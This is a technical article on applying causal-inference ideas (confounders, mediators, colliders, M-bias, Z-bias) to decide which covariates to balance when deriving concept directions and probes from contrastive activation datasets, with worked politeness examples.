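# Confounders, Mediators and Colliders: Choosing Which Covariates to Balance in Contrastive Activation Datasets

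## Concept directions and the three roles a covariate can play

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to represent a property of text, such as politeness, harmfulness or truthfulness. They usually compute it from a contrastive dataset, which consists of one set of texts with the concept and one without it. The two sets usually differ in other ways too. Polite replies tend to be longer than curt ones, for example, and they differ in subject and wording. Any property of the texts other than the concept is a covariate, and whoever builds the dataset has to decide whether to balance it, which means giving it the same distribution in both sets.

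Statisticians faced this decision when estimating the effects of medicines, schooling or smoking from records instead of experiments. Their answer depends on what causes what. They balance confounders, which are covariates that influence both the cause and the outcome. At least when they want to estimate the whole effect, they don't balance mediators, which are covariates through which the cause affects the outcome. They also avoid holding fixed or selecting on colliders, which are covariates that two other variables both influence.

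### How two sets of texts become a direction

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations. The activation at the last token depends on all the tokens before it, so it can carry information about the whole text.

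The plainest recipe for a direction is difference-in-means: run every text through the model, record one activation vector for each, average the vectors within each set and subtract. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula, which in words is

v = (mean of a(x) over texts with the concept) − (mean of a(x) over texts without it),

where a(x) is the activation that text x produces. Other recipes vary this one. Among those in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition subtracts the activations of a single pair of prompts, Contrastive Activation Addition averages the difference over many pairs, and a third method takes the first principal component of the pairwise differences, meaning the direction along which they vary most. All of them start from a contrast between texts, so anything else that differs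 systematically between the texts can end up in the vector too.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that learns a direction through training. It multiplies the activation by a vector of weights w to get a score, and training adjusts w until the score separates the two sets. The trained weights then serve as the direction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic version averages the score over all the tokens of a prompt and flags the prompt when the average exceeds a threshold. Their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs on live Gemini traffic. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which suggests that prompt length is worth considering.

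Directions have two main uses, detection and steering. To detect a concept, a researcher measures how far an activation lies along the direction and uses this to judge whether the concept is present. To steer a model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations during generation to bring out or suppress a behaviour. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) writes this addition as x + αd.

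Detection and steering require different things of the vector. Adlakha and Kuo (2023) give a parallel in *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER*, a primer for physics-education researchers. A student's mid-semester calculus grade helps to predict the final physics grade, but extra calculus drills may not raise the physics grade, and could lower it by taking time away from physics. A detector can likewise rely on a correlate of the concept for as long as the correlation holds, which it doesn't always do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Steering is an intervention, like assigning the drills, so a vector that is half politeness and half something else will push the model towards both.

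### A direction for politeness

Politeness is a common concept in this research. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), for example, includes the concept pair polite versus impolite, with "sorry" and "shut-up" as sample words. Suppose a team wants a direction for politeness in a reply. The team gathers a few thousand replies, sorts them into polite and curt, and looks at what else differs between the two groups.

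Topic is a confounder because it influences both politeness and wording. A complaint about a late refund draws apologies, while an argument about football draws insults. Topic also determines much of the vocabulary, so it would change the activations even if every text were equally polite.

Length also differs, but for another reason. A writer who decides to be polite adds phrases like "Thank you for your patience" and "I'm sorry to hear that", which make the text longer. Because politeness causes the extra length, length is a mediator.

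Suppose finally that each reply has a quality rating. Raters like polite replies and correct ones, so politeness and correctness both affect the rating, which makes it a collider.

### Observation and intervention

A causal graph records such claims by making each variable a node and drawing an arrow from one node to another when the first directly causes the second. The graph is based on a structural causal model, a list of assignments that compute each variable from its direct causes plus some random noise. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a machine-learning textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), treats such a model as a small program and uses a toy example to show why the arrows are useful.

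In their program, half the population exercises. People who exercise are never overweight and never develop heart disease. Of those who don't exercise, one third develop it, whatever they weigh. The overall rate of heart disease is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Among overweight people it is 1/3, since only people who don't exercise are overweight. If we edit the program to make everyone overweight and leave the other lines alone, the overall rate is still 1/6, so weight has no effect on heart disease in this population even though it predicts it.

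The edit is an intervention, written do(W := 1) using the do-operator. On the graph, it deletes every arrow into W. Conditioning on W = 1 instead leaves the program unchanged and selects only the runs in which W happened to be 1. Hardt and Recht then reverse one arrow, so that body weight drives exercise and only overweight people exercise. In that program, conditioning and intervening both give 1/6. Whether an observed difference is also causal therefore depends on the direction of the arrows.

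For a concept direction the outcome is a vector, but nothing else changes. Write P for politeness and A for the activation. With plenty of data, difference-in-means computes

E[A | P = 1] − E[A | P = 0],

the average activation on polite replies minus the average on curt ones. The total effect of politeness is

E[A | do(P = 1)] − E[A | do(P = 0)],

the average change in the activation if the same situations had received a polite reply instead of a curt one. When the two expressions disagree, politeness and activation are confounded, and the vector contains something that changing the politeness of a reply would not have produced.

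### Which paths to block

Association travels along paths in the graph, whichever way the arrows point, and every path is built from one or more of three patterns. Adlakha and Kuo illustrate the patterns with household examples.

In a chain, fire causes smoke and smoke sets off the alarm. If venting the room or running a fog machine keeps the smoke constant, fire no longer affects the alarm. In a fork, age gives children both bigger feet and better reading, so shoe size is related to reading ability until one compares children of the same age. In both patterns the path starts open, and conditioning on the middle variable blocks it. In a collider, two causes share an effect, as when good grades and athletic talent can each win a student a scholarship. The two may be unrelated across all students, but they are negatively related among scholarship holders, because a holder with poor grades probably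 won the scholarship through sport. Here the path is blocked until one conditions on the collider, and conditioning on a variable downstream of the collider partly opens it.

A back-door path from P to A is one that starts with an arrow pointing into P, such as P ← topic → A. It carries association without carrying any effect. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, state the resulting back-door criterion, which is due to Pearl. A set of covariates is sufficient to adjust for if

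- no covariate in the set is a descendant of the cause, and
- the set blocks every path between cause and outcome that contains an arrow into the cause.

Given such a set, the team compares polite with curt replies within each topic, such as refund complaints or football threads, then averages the differences, weighting each by how common its topic is. Giving topic the same distribution in the polite and curt replies achieves the same result in one step, provided that distribution is the one the team cares about.

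Adlakha and Kuo illustrate the rule with ten million simulated data points. X raises Z by 0.20, Z raises Y by 0.65, and X also raises Y directly by 0.35, all in standard deviations. In a contrastive dataset, X could be politeness, Z length and Y a single coordinate of the activation. The total effect of X on Y is 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.48, and a plain regression of Y on X recovers it. Adding Z to the regression lowers the coefficient to 0.35 because it removes the effect that runs through length. For the effect of Z on Y, X is a confounder, and leaving it out gives 0.72 when the true effect is 0.65. Which variables to adjust for, and whether length is a confounder, therefore depend on which effect is being estimated.

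Filtering replies by rating can bias the vector even if no one runs a regression. Suppose half the replies are polite and half are correct, independently of each other, and the team discards every reply with a low rating, which removes those that are both curt and wrong. All the remaining curt replies are correct, but only half the polite ones are. Subtracting curt from polite therefore gives the vector a component for error that has nothing to do with politeness. This filtering is a form of conditioning. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) describes drawing samples given a fixed value of a variable as keeping the subset that has that value.

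### Correlations that the collection made

Topic and politeness can be correlated in a dataset even if topic doesn't cause politeness. For example, a team might happen to download its polite replies from a hotel chain's help desk and its curt ones from a gaming forum. Topic would then correlate with politeness because of the team's choice of files, not because hotels as a subject make people polite.

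This makes no difference to the criterion. The choice of source determined both how polite a reply was likely to be and what it was about, so the graph contains the open path P ← source → topic → A, which starts with an arrow into P. Cinelli and colleagues include two graphs of this shape, in which an unobserved variable is the common cause of treatment and outcome, and the candidate covariate lies on a path from it. Adjusting for the covariate still removes the bias. Balancing topic therefore blocks this path even if nobody recorded the source. It won't block a second path, such as P ← source → formatting → A, which exists if forum posts are full of line breaks and help-desk emails are not.

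*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) runs its tests on a skewed collection, with about 90% of the examples from one topic cluster. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the two sets are a model's successes and failures on a reasoning task. When the failures fall mostly on one answer class, the difference vector captures the class label along with whatever separates good reasoning from bad.

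Randomisation prevents such paths because a coin toss shares no causes with anything. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed vectors from multiple-choice questions and shuffled whether the answer showing the behaviour was labelled A or B. Without the shuffle, the vector could have encoded the letter. The politeness team could similarly take a fixed list of customer messages and toss a coin for each to decide whether the writer should answer politely or curtly. This would balance topic on average without anyone measuring it, while length could still differ between polite and curt replies.

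### Direct effects, and the babies of smokers

A team may want a politeness vector that doesn't change reply length when they steer with it. In that case, they need a direct effect rather than the total effect. The direct effect is the change in A when politeness changes while an intervention holds length fixed. For a chosen length l, it is E[A | do(P = 1), do(L = l)] − E[A | do(P = 0), do(L = l)].

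A direct effect is always relative to a list of mediators. Weissman (2021), in *Invalid Methods of Causal Inference in Physics Education Research*, points out that "direct" only means that nobody has recorded the intermediate steps yet, and that controlling for enough mediators shrinks practically any effect to zero. Language models are an extreme case because their activations depend only on the text, so fixing every word leaves no direct effect of politeness. Researchers can use text to estimate the effect of politeness apart from length, but not apart from wording.

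Estimating even that takes more than equal lengths in both sets, and the best-known warning comes from epidemiology. Decades ago, Yerushalmy compared newborns of mothers who smoked with newborns of mothers who did not. *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality* recounts that the smokers' babies had higher mortality overall, but among babies of low birth weight, the smokers' babies had significantly lower mortality, which at face value suggests that smoking protects small babies. The two groups' mortality curves crossed at a birth weight of around 3,000 grams.

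The usual explanation is that smoking is only one cause of low birth weight, and others, such as malnutrition and birth defects, are much more dangerous. If a light baby's mother smoked, smoking may well be the cause, but if she didn't, the baby must be light for some other reason, quite possibly a worse one. Restricting the comparison to light babies therefore compares smokers' children with an unusually sick group. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, which quotes VanderWeele for this intuition, adds that adjusting for every common cause of smoking and mortality would not help if some common cause of birth weight and mortality remains unmeasured.

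In the graph, birth weight is both a mediator and a collider. It is a mediator on the path from smoking to death to the extent that being small itself harms a baby. It is also a collider because the arrows from smoking and malnutrition meet there. An analyst who holds birth weight fixed to remove the mediated effect also opens the path through malnutrition.

Collider bias is only one proposed explanation for the crossover. Another recalculates the death rates over all fetuses still at risk. How much of the crossover collider bias explains is an empirical question, and researchers are still studying related puzzles. *Does Adjusting for Causal Intermediate Confounders Resolve the Perinatal Crossover Paradox?* examines one in which preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, appears to have a protective "direct" effect on infant survival when preterm birth is treated as the mediator.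 The mechanism behind collider bias is arithmetic, though, and it also applies to text.

Reply length depends on more than politeness, most obviously on how much the writer explains. If polite and curt replies are matched at forty words each, and the polite reply uses ten of them for thanks and apologies, it has thirty left for substance, while the curt one has all forty. The matched sets now differ in content, so the difference vector leans towards "explains less". Cinelli and colleagues work out the linear version, for a graph in which the cause acts on the outcome only through the mediator and a hidden variable influences both mediator and outcome. The true direct effect is zero, but adjusting for the mediator gives a nonzero coefficient, which is negative if all the links are positive. The estimate of the total effect, made without the adjustment, is unbiased. A team that wants the direct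 effect has to balance the amount of explanation too, and needs some way to measure it.

### Where the advice on "bad controls" comes from

*The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (Rosenbaum, 1984) is the standard early reference on adjusting for something the treatment has already affected. Rosenbaum wrote that no single course of action suits all observational studies, and that adjusting and not adjusting can each produce bias, for different reasons, though people often cite the paper as a prohibition on adjusting. He named two circumstances in which adjusting may be advisable. In the first, the later variable stands in for an earlier one that nobody recorded, as when test scores from the second year of high school replace missing earlier scores. In the second, the groups differ a lot on a later variable that the treatment was never expected to change much. In both,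 he wanted the analyst to check how far the conclusion depends on assumptions about the treatment's effect on that variable.

The second circumstance fits text datasets fairly well. If the polite replies are three times as long as the curt ones, thank-yous cannot account for all of the extra length, and something about how the replies were collected probably accounts for the rest.

In their 2009 econometrics textbook, which Cinelli and colleagues quote, Angrist and Pischke write that "bad controls are variables that are themselves outcome variables", and that good controls were already fixed when the cause took its value. Epidemiologists have a similar rule against what they call overadjustment. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as control for an intermediate variable on the causal path, or for a downstream proxy of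 one.

Whether a variable comes before or after the cause is a decent first guess at whether to adjust for it, and later graph-based work has mostly been about where that guess fails. Some variables that come after the cause are harmless to adjust for, and some that come before it are not. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017) quote Rosenbaum's later writing that "there is little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", but give two graphs in which such adjustment does harm. Both graphs have plausible versions in text.

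The first is known as M-bias. Suppose a company's house style determines how polite its replies are, the difficulty of its product determines how technical they are, and both influence whether it answers by email or by chat. Although the channel is chosen before the reply is written, it is still a collider between house style and difficulty, so balancing it creates a correlation between politeness and technical vocabulary that wasn't there before. If the channel also directly affects the wording, balancing it blocks one biasing path and opens another, and we cannot tell from the graph alone which bias is smaller.

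The second, Z-bias, involves a covariate that affects the outcome only through the cause. Suppose a coin toss decided which writers were told to be polite, and some ignored the instruction for reasons related to topic. The instruction is the only source of variation in politeness that is independent of topic. Balancing it removes that variation and leaves the variation that topic drives, so in a linear model any bias from topic grows.

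The role a covariate plays cannot be determined from the activations alone. Adlakha and Kuo show that a chain and a fork produce identical regression results, although the correct causal coefficient is zero for only one of them. In the politeness data, length is a mediator because writers chose how polite to be, and that choice affected the length of their replies. If the replies had been text messages with a strict character limit, the limit would have made writers leave out polite phrases, and the same correlation between length and politeness would have called for balancing length.

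## How balancing a covariate changes the direction: derivations with numbers

A small model with made-up numbers shows how far a direction moves when a team balances a covariate, and whether it moves towards the target or away from it. Write **h** for the activation vector and C for the concept, with C = 1 for a polite reply and C = 0 for a curt one. The target is still the total effect of politeness,

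E[**h** | do(C = 1)] − E[**h** | do(C = 0)].

Difference-in-means estimates the same expression without the do-operator. Cho derives how this conditional average differs from the interventional one when a covariate Z influences both C and the outcome. The interventional average weights each value of Z by its overall probability. The conditional average multiplies that weight by p(C | Z) / p(C), which gives extra weight to values of Z that make the concept more likely than average.

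### A model with three directions

Assume that the activation is a sum of separate contributions:

**h** = **a**C + **b**Z + **u**U + noise.

Z and U are two other properties of the text. Like C, each is either 0 or 1. The vectors **a**, **b** and **u** have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and the noise averages to zero whatever the text is like. Averaging within each set and subtracting gives

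**a** + (gap in Z) × **b** + (gap in U) × **u**,

where the gap in Z is the share of polite replies with Z = 1 minus the share of curt replies with Z = 1, and likewise for U. Most of what follows consists of working out these two gaps.

Topic may move real activations much further than politeness does. If **b** were three times as long as **a**, a gap of 0.6 would leave the direction with a cosine of only 0.49 to **a**, compared with 0.86 when **b** has length one. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The angle between **a** and **b** matters less. With **b** at length one, the direction's cosine to **a** rises to 0.93 if **a** and **b** have a cosine of 0.5, and falls to 0.80 if they have a cosine of −0.5. Skewed data can produce errors nearly as large as the largest of these. In one test in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation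 Steering*, a mean-difference vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction itself.

The model also assumes that contributions add, so politeness shifts the activation by the same amount in a refund thread as in a football thread. If the shift differs between threads, there is no single politeness vector to recover, and the estimate depends on the mix of texts.

### One set of frequencies, two causal stories

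Let Z = 1 mean that the reply concerns a refund. Half of all messages do. Writers answer refund complaints politely 80% of the time and everything else politely 20% of the time. Two thousand replies would then divide like this:

| | Refund (Z = 1) | Other topic (Z = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Polite (C = 1) | 800 | 200 |
| Curt (C = 0) | 200 | 800 |

The gap in Z is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so difference-in-means gives **a** + 0.6**b**. Its cosine with **a** is 1/√(1 + 0.6²) = 0.857, an angle of about 31 degrees. Steering the model ten units towards politeness with this direction also pushes it six units towards refunds.

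The total effect is **a** alone. Making every reply polite, or every reply curt, would not change the topics of the messages. Half would still concern refunds in either case, so the **b** terms cancel. To get **a** from the data, the team can discard 600 polite refund replies and 600 curt replies on other topics, which leaves 200 texts in each cell. It can also keep every text and divide each one's weight by Cho's ratio, p(C | Z) / p(C), which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the two large cells and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the two small ones. This gives all four cells equal total weight.

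In another example with the same numbers, Z = 1 means that the reply is long. A coin toss decides whether the writer is polite. Polite writers produce a long reply 80% of the time, and curt writers do so 20% of the time. The expected counts are again 800, 200, 200 and 800, and the direction is again **a** + 0.6**b**. This direction is now correct, because 80% of replies would be long if every reply were made polite and 20% would be long if every reply were made curt, so the difference of 0.6**b** is part of the effect of politeness.

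If the team cuts this dataset down to 200 texts per cell, it gets **a**, the direct effect of politeness with length fixed. If the team wants the total effect instead, this balancing is overcontrol, because the vector leaves out the effect politeness has through length.

Balancing a proxy for the mediator, meaning a variable that the mediator influences, also removes part of the effect that passes through the mediator. Cinelli and colleagues give the linear formula for this case. If the links from cause to mediator, mediator to outcome, and mediator to proxy all have strength 0.5, in standard deviations, the total effect is 0.25 and the adjusted estimate is 0.20. If the link from mediator to proxy rises to 0.9, the estimate falls to 0.06. A team that chooses not to balance length but does balance the number of sentences therefore still removes most of the effect that passes through length.

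### No statistic separates the two stories

In both stories the four cells have the same probabilities and the activation depends on C and Z in the same way, so the joint distribution of concept, covariate and activation is identical. Any number the team can compute from the data, such as a cosine, a correlation or a probe's accuracy, therefore has the same expected value in both, and more data won't help tell them apart. Statistical tests for causal structure mostly rely on finding pairs of variables that become independent once others are fixed, but here every pair is directly linked in both graphs, so no such pairs exist.

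Adlakha and Kuo give a starker example with three variables whose correlations are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. Six different causal graphs fit these correlations. In the first, A influences C both directly and through B, and the total effect of A on C is 0.20. Reversing only the arrow between A and B turns B from a mediator into a confounder and changes the effect to −0.27, even though every path coefficient keeps the same value. In three of the other graphs, C comes before A, so changing A does not affect C.

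A better fit doesn't show that an analysis is correct either. In their main simulation, the correct analysis for the total effect leaves out the mediator and explains 23% of the variance in the outcome, while the incorrect analysis, which includes the mediator, explains 63%. Cho notes that algorithms for discovering causal structure from data also need assumptions, such as a criterion for what makes one structure better than another.

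The team can tell the stories apart by knowing how the texts were produced, or by changing how they are produced. They can run the earlier coin-toss experiment on a few hundred messages and count how often Z = 1 among the polite and the curt replies. The gap between the two rates disappears if Z is the topic of the message, but stays at 0.6 if Z is reply length and politeness causes it. The team doesn't have to run the language model for this test.

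It may well find something in between, such as a gap of 0.25. Politeness would then produce part of the original gap of 0.6, and the team's data collection would produce the rest. Under the additive model, the total effect is **a** + 0.25**b**, but the raw dataset gives **a** + 0.6**b** and the fully balanced one gives **a**. The team could get the total effect by balancing partially, subsampling until the gap is 0.25, provided nothing else confounds the comparison.

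### A filter can create a gap that wasn't there

For the collider, we drop Z and return to the rating filter from the politeness example. U = 1 means that the reply is correct, and C and U are independent fair coins. Before filtering, the gap in U is zero, so difference-in-means correctly gives **a**.

The filter removes the replies that are both curt and wrong. The gap in U is now 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the direction becomes

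**a** − 0.5**u**,

with a cosine of 0.894 to **a**. Nothing about the language model changed and nobody edited a text. The team discarded a quarter of its data, and steering towards politeness now also pushes the model away from being correct.

Hardt and Recht give the usual name for a correlation that selection creates in this way, Berkson's paradox.

A filter that removes only some of the curt, wrong replies distorts the direction less. Suppose the team keeps a fraction q of them. The correct share among the remaining curt replies is then 1/(1 + q), and the gap is 1/2 − 1/(1 + q). With q = 0.5, the direction is **a** − 0.17**u**. The sign of the **u** term also depends on the filtering rule. For instance, a filter that keeps only texts in which C and U agree gives **a** + **u**, because every remaining polite reply is correct and every remaining curt one is wrong.

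Collider bias can also reverse an effect. In Adlakha and Kuo's simulated data, X raises Z by 0.20 standard deviations, but adjusting for a variable that X and Z both influence changes the estimate to −0.19. Cinelli and colleagues caution that selecting on a collider and adjusting for it in a regression can produce biases of different size and sign, so a regression formula is only a rough guide to the bias from filtering texts.

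If the team recorded U, it can still recover **a** by comparing polite and curt texts among the correct replies, where both remain. The wrong replies that remain are all polite, so they allow no such comparison. The method therefore works only because politeness has the same effect in correct and wrong replies, which is true in this model by construction.

### Length as a mediator and a collider at once

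Length is rarely as simple as in the first story. Suppose a reply is long if the writer is polite or goes into detail, and short otherwise. U = 1 now stands for detail, C and U are again independent fair coins, and Z depends on both.

Without balancing, all the polite replies are long and half of the curt ones are. The gap in length is 0.5 and the gap in detail is zero, so the direction is **a** + 0.5**b**, which is the correct total effect. A team that wants the direct effect, **a**, might compare only long replies. Every long curt reply is detailed, because only detail makes a curt reply long, but only half of the long polite replies are detailed. The gap in length is now zero, but the gap in detail is −0.5, so the direction becomes **a** − 0.5**u**.

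| Replies compared | Direction | Cosine with direct effect **a** | Cosine with total effect **a** + 0.5**b** |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | **a** + 0.5**b** | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Long only | **a** − 0.5**u** | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Long and detailed only | **a** | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Balancing length has replaced an unwanted length component with an unwanted "less detail" component of the same size, so the team is no closer to the direct effect. The new component is arguably worse, because the team will think it has solved the problem, and slightly vague replies are harder to notice than slightly long ones. The team can recover **a** by comparing replies that are both long and detailed.

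Short replies can't help here because they are all curt. Splitting an effect into parts requires, among other conditions, that every combination of cause and mediators have some chance of occurring (Zhou and Wodtke, 2025, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*).

### Mediators that share a cause with the activation

Detail is an example of a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. In the linear case described earlier, where the true direct effect is zero, Cinelli and colleagues' formula gives an adjusted estimate of minus the product of three links (cause to mediator, hidden variable to mediator, and hidden variable to outcome), divided by one minus the square of the first link. The estimate is −0.03 when all three links are 0.3 and −0.17 when all three are 0.5.

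Zhou and Wodtke's conditions therefore rule out unmeasured common causes of any two of the cause, the mediator and the outcome. Social scientists can seldom be sure that these conditions hold. Researchers working with activations are in a somewhat better position, because the language model's only input is the text. A writer's expertise or mood can influence the activation only through the words, so whatever confounds length and activation is in the text. The team could measure it, but would have to know which of the text's many properties to look for.

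A further condition, which is harder to meet, is that nothing the concept influences must confound the link between mediator and outcome, even if the team has measured it. This condition probably fails all the time in text. For example, polite writers may well explain more, in which case politeness affects detail, and detail affects both length (the mediator) and the activation (the outcome).

Give that some numbers. Politeness raises the share of detailed replies from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance that a reply is long is 0.1, plus 0.3 if it is polite, plus 0.4 if it is detailed. In total, politeness raises the share of long replies by 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, and its total effect on the activation is **a** + 0.38**b** + 0.2**u**. Zhou and Wodtke's path-specific decomposition divides such a total into three pieces:

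- **a**, which passes through neither length nor detail
- 0.3**b**, which passes through length alone
- 0.2**u** + 0.08**b**, which passes through detail, including the extra length that detail brings

Now the team wants to know the effect of politeness when an editor holds length fixed. Polite replies would still be more detailed, so the correct direction is **a** + 0.2**u**. Balancing length alone, by reweighting both sets to the overall mix of long and short replies, gives roughly **a** + 0.04**u**, because collider bias cancels most of the real difference in detail. Balancing both length and detail gives **a**, which is also wrong because it removes that difference entirely.

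The team can calculate the direction it wants from the mean activation for every combination of politeness, length and detail. It picks one length, then averages over detail separately for polite and curt replies, using their natural rates of detail (0.7 and 0.5). The difference between the two averages is **a** + 0.2**u**. No dataset in which detail has the same distribution on both sides can reproduce this difference.

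Zhou and Wodtke also pose an easier question, which is what effect passes through neither length nor detail when the two are treated as a bundle. Here that effect is **a**, and for many teams it may be the more sensible target.

### M-bias, and why it is often small

In M-bias, the collider comes before the concept, as the channel (email or chat) did in the earlier example. The other colliders so far all came after it.

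Suppose half of companies have a polite house style and, independently, half have a difficult product. Companies with a polite style send polite replies 80% of the time, and the others 20%. A difficult product makes the reply technical, which adds **u** to the activation. The company uses email if its style is polite or its product is difficult, and chat otherwise.

Before balancing, politeness and difficulty are unrelated and the direction is **a**. Among emails, 56% of the polite replies and 83% of the curt ones concern a difficult product. None of the chat replies do. Balancing the channel at its overall mix of three emails to one chat gives **a** − 0.21**u**. The bias is fairly mild. This direction has a cosine of 0.979 to **a**, compared with 0.857 if the team had left the confounder unbalanced. The extra step between house style and politeness weakens the bias.

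Two camps in statistics argued for a long time about how much this matters. Donald Rubin, like Rosenbaum, recommended balancing everything that precedes the treatment. Judea Pearl objected that this could introduce M-bias, using Rubin's example of the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Controlling for seat-belt use could bias the estimate, even though it comes before the disease and looks harmless, because seat-belt use could reflect both a person's attitude to social norms, which influences smoking, and their attitude to health, which influences cancer. Rubin thought such structures were rare, comparing them to "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its point".

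Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, calculated the bias for linear models. It is close to minus the product of the four links in the M. With every link at 0.2 it is −0.0016, and with every link at 0.3 it is −0.0082. The bias for the confounded mediator is a product of only three links, so at 0.3 it is more than three times as large. We therefore can't assume it is small just because M-bias is.

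They then relaxed the structure, since an exact M requires the two hidden causes to be independent. If the causes are correlated, and that correlation and the other links are all 0.2, both estimates are biased, but the adjusted one has only about 71% of the bias of the unadjusted one. Adjusting helps much more if the covariate is also an ordinary confounder. With six links of 0.2, the bias is then 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. When all six links are equal, adjusting was better across 74.9% of the possible values, and worse only when the links were extremely strong. In the seat-belt case, they thought it likely that income and family background shape both attitudes, and that attitudes to health also affect whether people smoke, either of which would favour adjusting.

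A concept label is binary, and Ding and Miratrix also checked that case. By their formulas, both biases are about 1.6 times as large when the two sets are equal in size, and the comparison between the two biases hardly changes.

For text datasets, this mostly supports balancing a covariate that clearly precedes the concept, even if someone can draw an M-structure around it. However, Ding and Miratrix's biases become large when its causes almost completely determine the covariate, which they regard as rare in social science. At the limit of the equal-links model, where each link is 0.71, the formula gives a bias of a third. Near-complete determination is common in data pipelines, because code applies routing rules and word limits without noise. If the team knows that such a rule depends on two variables, it should calculate the bias before balancing on the result.

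### Covariates that only affect the activation

Some covariates influence the activation but are unrelated to the concept. Suppose half the customers mention their pet, regardless of how they are answered. The gap in pet mentions between the two sets of examples is then zero on average, so the direction is unbiased whether or not the team balances pet mentions.

In a finite sample the gap is rarely exactly zero. With 50 texts in each set, its typical size is √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimated direction contains about 0.1 of the pet vector, with a random sign. Balancing removes this component. One such component hardly matters, but texts vary in hundreds of ways. If a hundred covariates of this kind have vectors at right angles to each other and to **a**, their combined error has length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same length as **a**, and the cosine with **a** falls to about 0.71. With 5,000 texts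 in each set, the cosine would be 0.995. Writing a polite and a curt reply to the same message balances everything about the message at once, which is a large part of the appeal of paired datasets.

Balancing a covariate that affects only the concept increases random error without removing any bias. For example, a manager might insist on politeness on certain days, and the day might not otherwise affect the text. If the split is 80 to 20, balancing the day discards 1,200 of 2,000 texts and makes the random error about 1.6 times as large. It can also cause Z-bias, which amplifies any remaining confounding. In the linear case, Cinelli and colleagues' formula gives a factor of 1/(1 − 0.6²), an increase of 56%. When several sets of covariates would each remove the bias, they advise choosing the variables closer to the outcome over those closer to the cause.

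By the same reasoning, the team can reduce noise from length while keeping length as a mediator. Some writers are wordy whether or not they are polite. Wordiness causes length and isn't caused by politeness, so balancing wordiness removes some of the random variation and leaves the path from politeness through length intact. The team would need to know who wrote each text, or have the same people write both sets.

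### When contributions don't add

If the model includes a term **k**CZ, politeness shifts the activation by **a** in ordinary threads and by **a** + **k** in refund threads. Balancing topic still removes the confounding, but the direction becomes **a** + p**k**, where p is the share of refund threads in the balanced data. With 200 texts in each cell, p is 0.5 and the direction is **a** + 0.5**k**. If 90% of the messages in deployment concern refunds, the relevant average effect is **a** + 0.9**k**, so the direction from the balanced dataset is off by 0.4**k**.

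When Z is a mediator, the interaction means there is no longer a single direct effect. With length as Z, the direct effect is **a** if every reply is fixed as short and **a** + **k** if every reply is fixed as long. Zhou and Wodtke use a third version, the natural direct effect, in which each polite reply has the length it would have had if it had been curt. Because 20% of curt replies are long, this effect is **a** + 0.2**k**. The rest of the total effect, 0.6**b** + 0.6**k**, is the indirect effect. A team that reports a "length-controlled" direction should therefore state which reply lengths it used to compute that direction.

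Some concepts depend only on how variables combine, not on any single variable. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits activations into an overall mean, a term for each of three input variables and terms for their combinations. It proves that steering with its vectors for the difference between two of the inputs is equivalent to difference-in-means steering. The terms for individual inputs all vanish in that average, so only the combination terms can contribute. A similar concept in text might be whether a reply matches the customer's level of formality. If formal and informal messages are equally common, and each kind has as many matching replies as mismatching ones, then the matching and mismatching sets have the same proportions of formal messages and formal replies. A purely additive model would then predict a direction of length zero, even though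 a language model may represent the match well.

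## What each extraction method holds fixed

A team can balance a covariate by writing the texts differently, selecting among existing texts, changing how it computes the vector, or editing the vector afterwards. These methods control for different things, and some control for covariates the team never listed. A team that uses a method suited to a confounder may unintentionally remove a mediator.

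In the refund example, plain difference-in-means gave **a** + 0.6**b**. That is right if Z is length and politeness causes it, but if Z is the topic of the message, the right answer is **a**.

### Pairs and matches

A minimal pair consists of two versions of one text that differ, as far as possible, only in the concept. It holds fixed everything that preceded the edit, including the customer's message, its topic and properties nobody recorded. Whether it also holds a mediator fixed depends on the instructions. If a writer answers each message once politely and once curtly, length can vary and the pairs give the total effect. If an editor has to keep the length the same, the pairs give something closer to the direct effect, and the thank-yous replace other content. Subtracting within pairs adds no further control, because the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the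 polite and curt means.

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses paired texts for truthfulness and unpaired texts for sentiment. For truthfulness, it contrasts correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so the subject of the question cancels. For sentiment, it subtracts the average over negative sentences from the average over unrelated positive ones, so any other difference between the two groups stays in the vector.

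Matching pairs existing texts, for example each polite reply with a curt one on the same topic. It holds fixed only the covariates the team matched on. If length is a mediator, matching on it removes the effect that runs through length and risks the collider bias described earlier.

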